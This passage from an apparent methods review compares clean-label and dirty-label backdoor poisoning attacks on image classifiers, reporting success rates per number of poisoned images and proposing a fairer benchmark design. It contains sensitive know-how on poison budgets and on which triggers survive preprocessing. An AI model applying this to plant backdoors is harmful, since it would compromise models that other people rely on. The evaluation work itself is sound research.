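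Mixed units can also mislead. If a paper gives a new attack's poisoning rate as a share of the training set and an older attack's as a share of the target class, the new attack appears to need far fewer poisoned examples, even if every number is correct.

### The plain patch, with and without false labels

The results for the BadNets patch on correctly labelled images differ less than they first appear to. Tsipras and colleagues tested every class with 1,250 poisoned images, and the success rate exceeded 50% for only one. *Wicked Oddities* reports 78.28% with 1,000, but for a single class. The two results could be compatible if that class was an easy one. The two papers may also have used different patterns. *Wicked Oddities* took its pattern from Tsipras and colleagues, who designed one-corner and four-corner versions, but it doesn't specify which version it used.

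With 500 poisoned images, *Wicked Oddities* measured a success rate of 45.01%, fairly close to the 37.24% that Wu and colleagues reported for randomly chosen images. The choice of network matters more when fewer images are poisoned. With 250 randomly chosen images, the patch succeeded 30.81% of the time on a ResNet-18 and 63.24% on a VGG19. With 1,000, the two rates were within two percentage points of each other.

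Zeng and colleagues needed about 3,500 poisoned bird images to pass 90% success, which gave the budget ratio of about 140 for this patch. The ratio might well be lower with the class and training recipe in *Wicked Oddities*, because 1,000 images already came within 12 points of 90% there. But the paper reports no dirty-label attack, so that ratio can't be calculated.

Results for dirty-label attacks are no more consistent. With 25 mislabelled images, the BadNets patch had a success rate of 88.12% in tests by Zeng and colleagues on CIFAR-10, and 69.25% in tests by Wu and colleagues, probably on CIFAR-100. In membership-auditing tests by Chen and colleagues, it reached 55.54% on a ResNet-18. BackdoorBench used twice as many images and measured 1.23%. A clean-label attack with a 60% success rate from 25 images would be 28 points below the BadNets result from Zeng and colleagues, but almost 59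 points above the one from BackdoorBench.

### Unequal knowledge and unequal effort

Attackers in these comparisons also have different amounts of data. Zeng and colleagues call their own comparison unfair because the older clean-label attacks use images from other classes. This favours the older attacks, which makes the win by *NARCISSUS* more impressive. *Checkerboard* also gives its rivals one advantage by letting them train a surrogate with the same architecture as the victim.

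An attacker who sees less of the target class also succeeds less often, but not by much. In *Wicked Oddities*, SIG with 250 carefully chosen images succeeded 76.35% of the time when the attacker could choose from the whole class, and 68.92% when the attacker could choose from only a fifth of it. That was still better than the 50.28% for random images from the whole class.

Other test choices also favour a paper's own attack. The label-consistent attack needs hundreds of images but is tested with only 20 or 25. The hidden-trigger attack assumes a frozen network, but the victims in these tests train from scratch. *NARCISSUS* relies on tripling its own trigger but doesn't triple its rival's. In each of the three papers that introduced a new attack, the new one beats the older clean-label attacks under the main test conditions, often by 75 points or more. This need not be dishonest, since researchers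 design an attack for the conditions they find important and then test every attack under those conditions. A score near zero for an older attack shows that it fails under those conditions, but not how many images it would need to succeed.

### Designing a fair test

A fair comparison of dirty-label and clean-label attacks would use the same dataset, network, training schedule, augmentation and preprocessing for both. Preprocessing matters because it can change which trigger works best. In *Checkerboard*, a Gaussian blur that lowered clean accuracy by only about 1.5 points cut the success rate of the single-pixel chessboard trigger from 95.72% to 0.67%, while a coarser chessboard with 100 poisoned images still reached 70.84%. Researchers would also need to repeat the comparison on at least one other network and on a dataset with small classes, because rankings change with network and class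 size.

Both attackers would have the same two limits on the trigger, one for training and one for testing. Patches and whole-image patterns are hard to put on one scale, so it is simplest to test them separately, with a fixed area for patches and a fixed bound for patterns. One round would use the same trigger strength in training and testing, and another would let both attackers amplify the trigger by the same factor at test time. A test that lets only one attacker use a bold trigger can't isolate the effect of the false labels, even though a real dirty-label attacker has no reason to use a faint trigger when the false label is visible anyway.

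The dirty-label and clean-label attacks would then each use their best trigger from the same set, including the BadNets patch, Blended, the *NARCISSUS* pattern and the chessboard. Running every trigger with both kinds of label would also supply the missing result for *NARCISSUS* with false labels. Both attacks would need equal tuning effort, and the final scores would have to come from separate runs so that picking the luckiest tuning result doesn't inflate either score.

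Each attacker would also choose its own images. Using one selection rule for both would be unfair, because the rule of Wu and colleagues helps clean-label attacks and hurts dirty-label ones. The comparison should test the clean-label attacker twice, once with access to the whole dataset and once with access to only the target class, to separate the effect of labels from the effect of data access.

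Dirty-label and clean-label attacks should each get a full curve of success rate against the number of poisoned images, from one image up to the whole target class. If each count is k times the one before, the count needed for a given success rate is known only to within a factor of k, and the budget ratio R between the two attacks to within a factor of k². Doubling the count each time leaves a fourfold range for R, while multiplying it by about 1.4 leaves a twofold range. On CIFAR-10, doubling from 1 to 4,096 and adding 5,000 makes 14 counts. With ten target classes, five repetitions and two kinds of label, that is 1,400 trained models for each trigger. A coarse first pass would avoid many of these runs, because only the counts near 50% and 90% success need close spacing. Every repetition should use new poisoned images and a new starting point for training, or the error bars will be too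 small.

Finally, the researchers would measure a baseline success rate by applying every trigger, at its test strength, to models trained on the same data without poison. They would calculate the budget ratio only at success rates well above that baseline, and report it as a range at both 50% and 90% success. If one attack never reached the chosen rate, they would report a bound on the ratio instead of leaving the result out.
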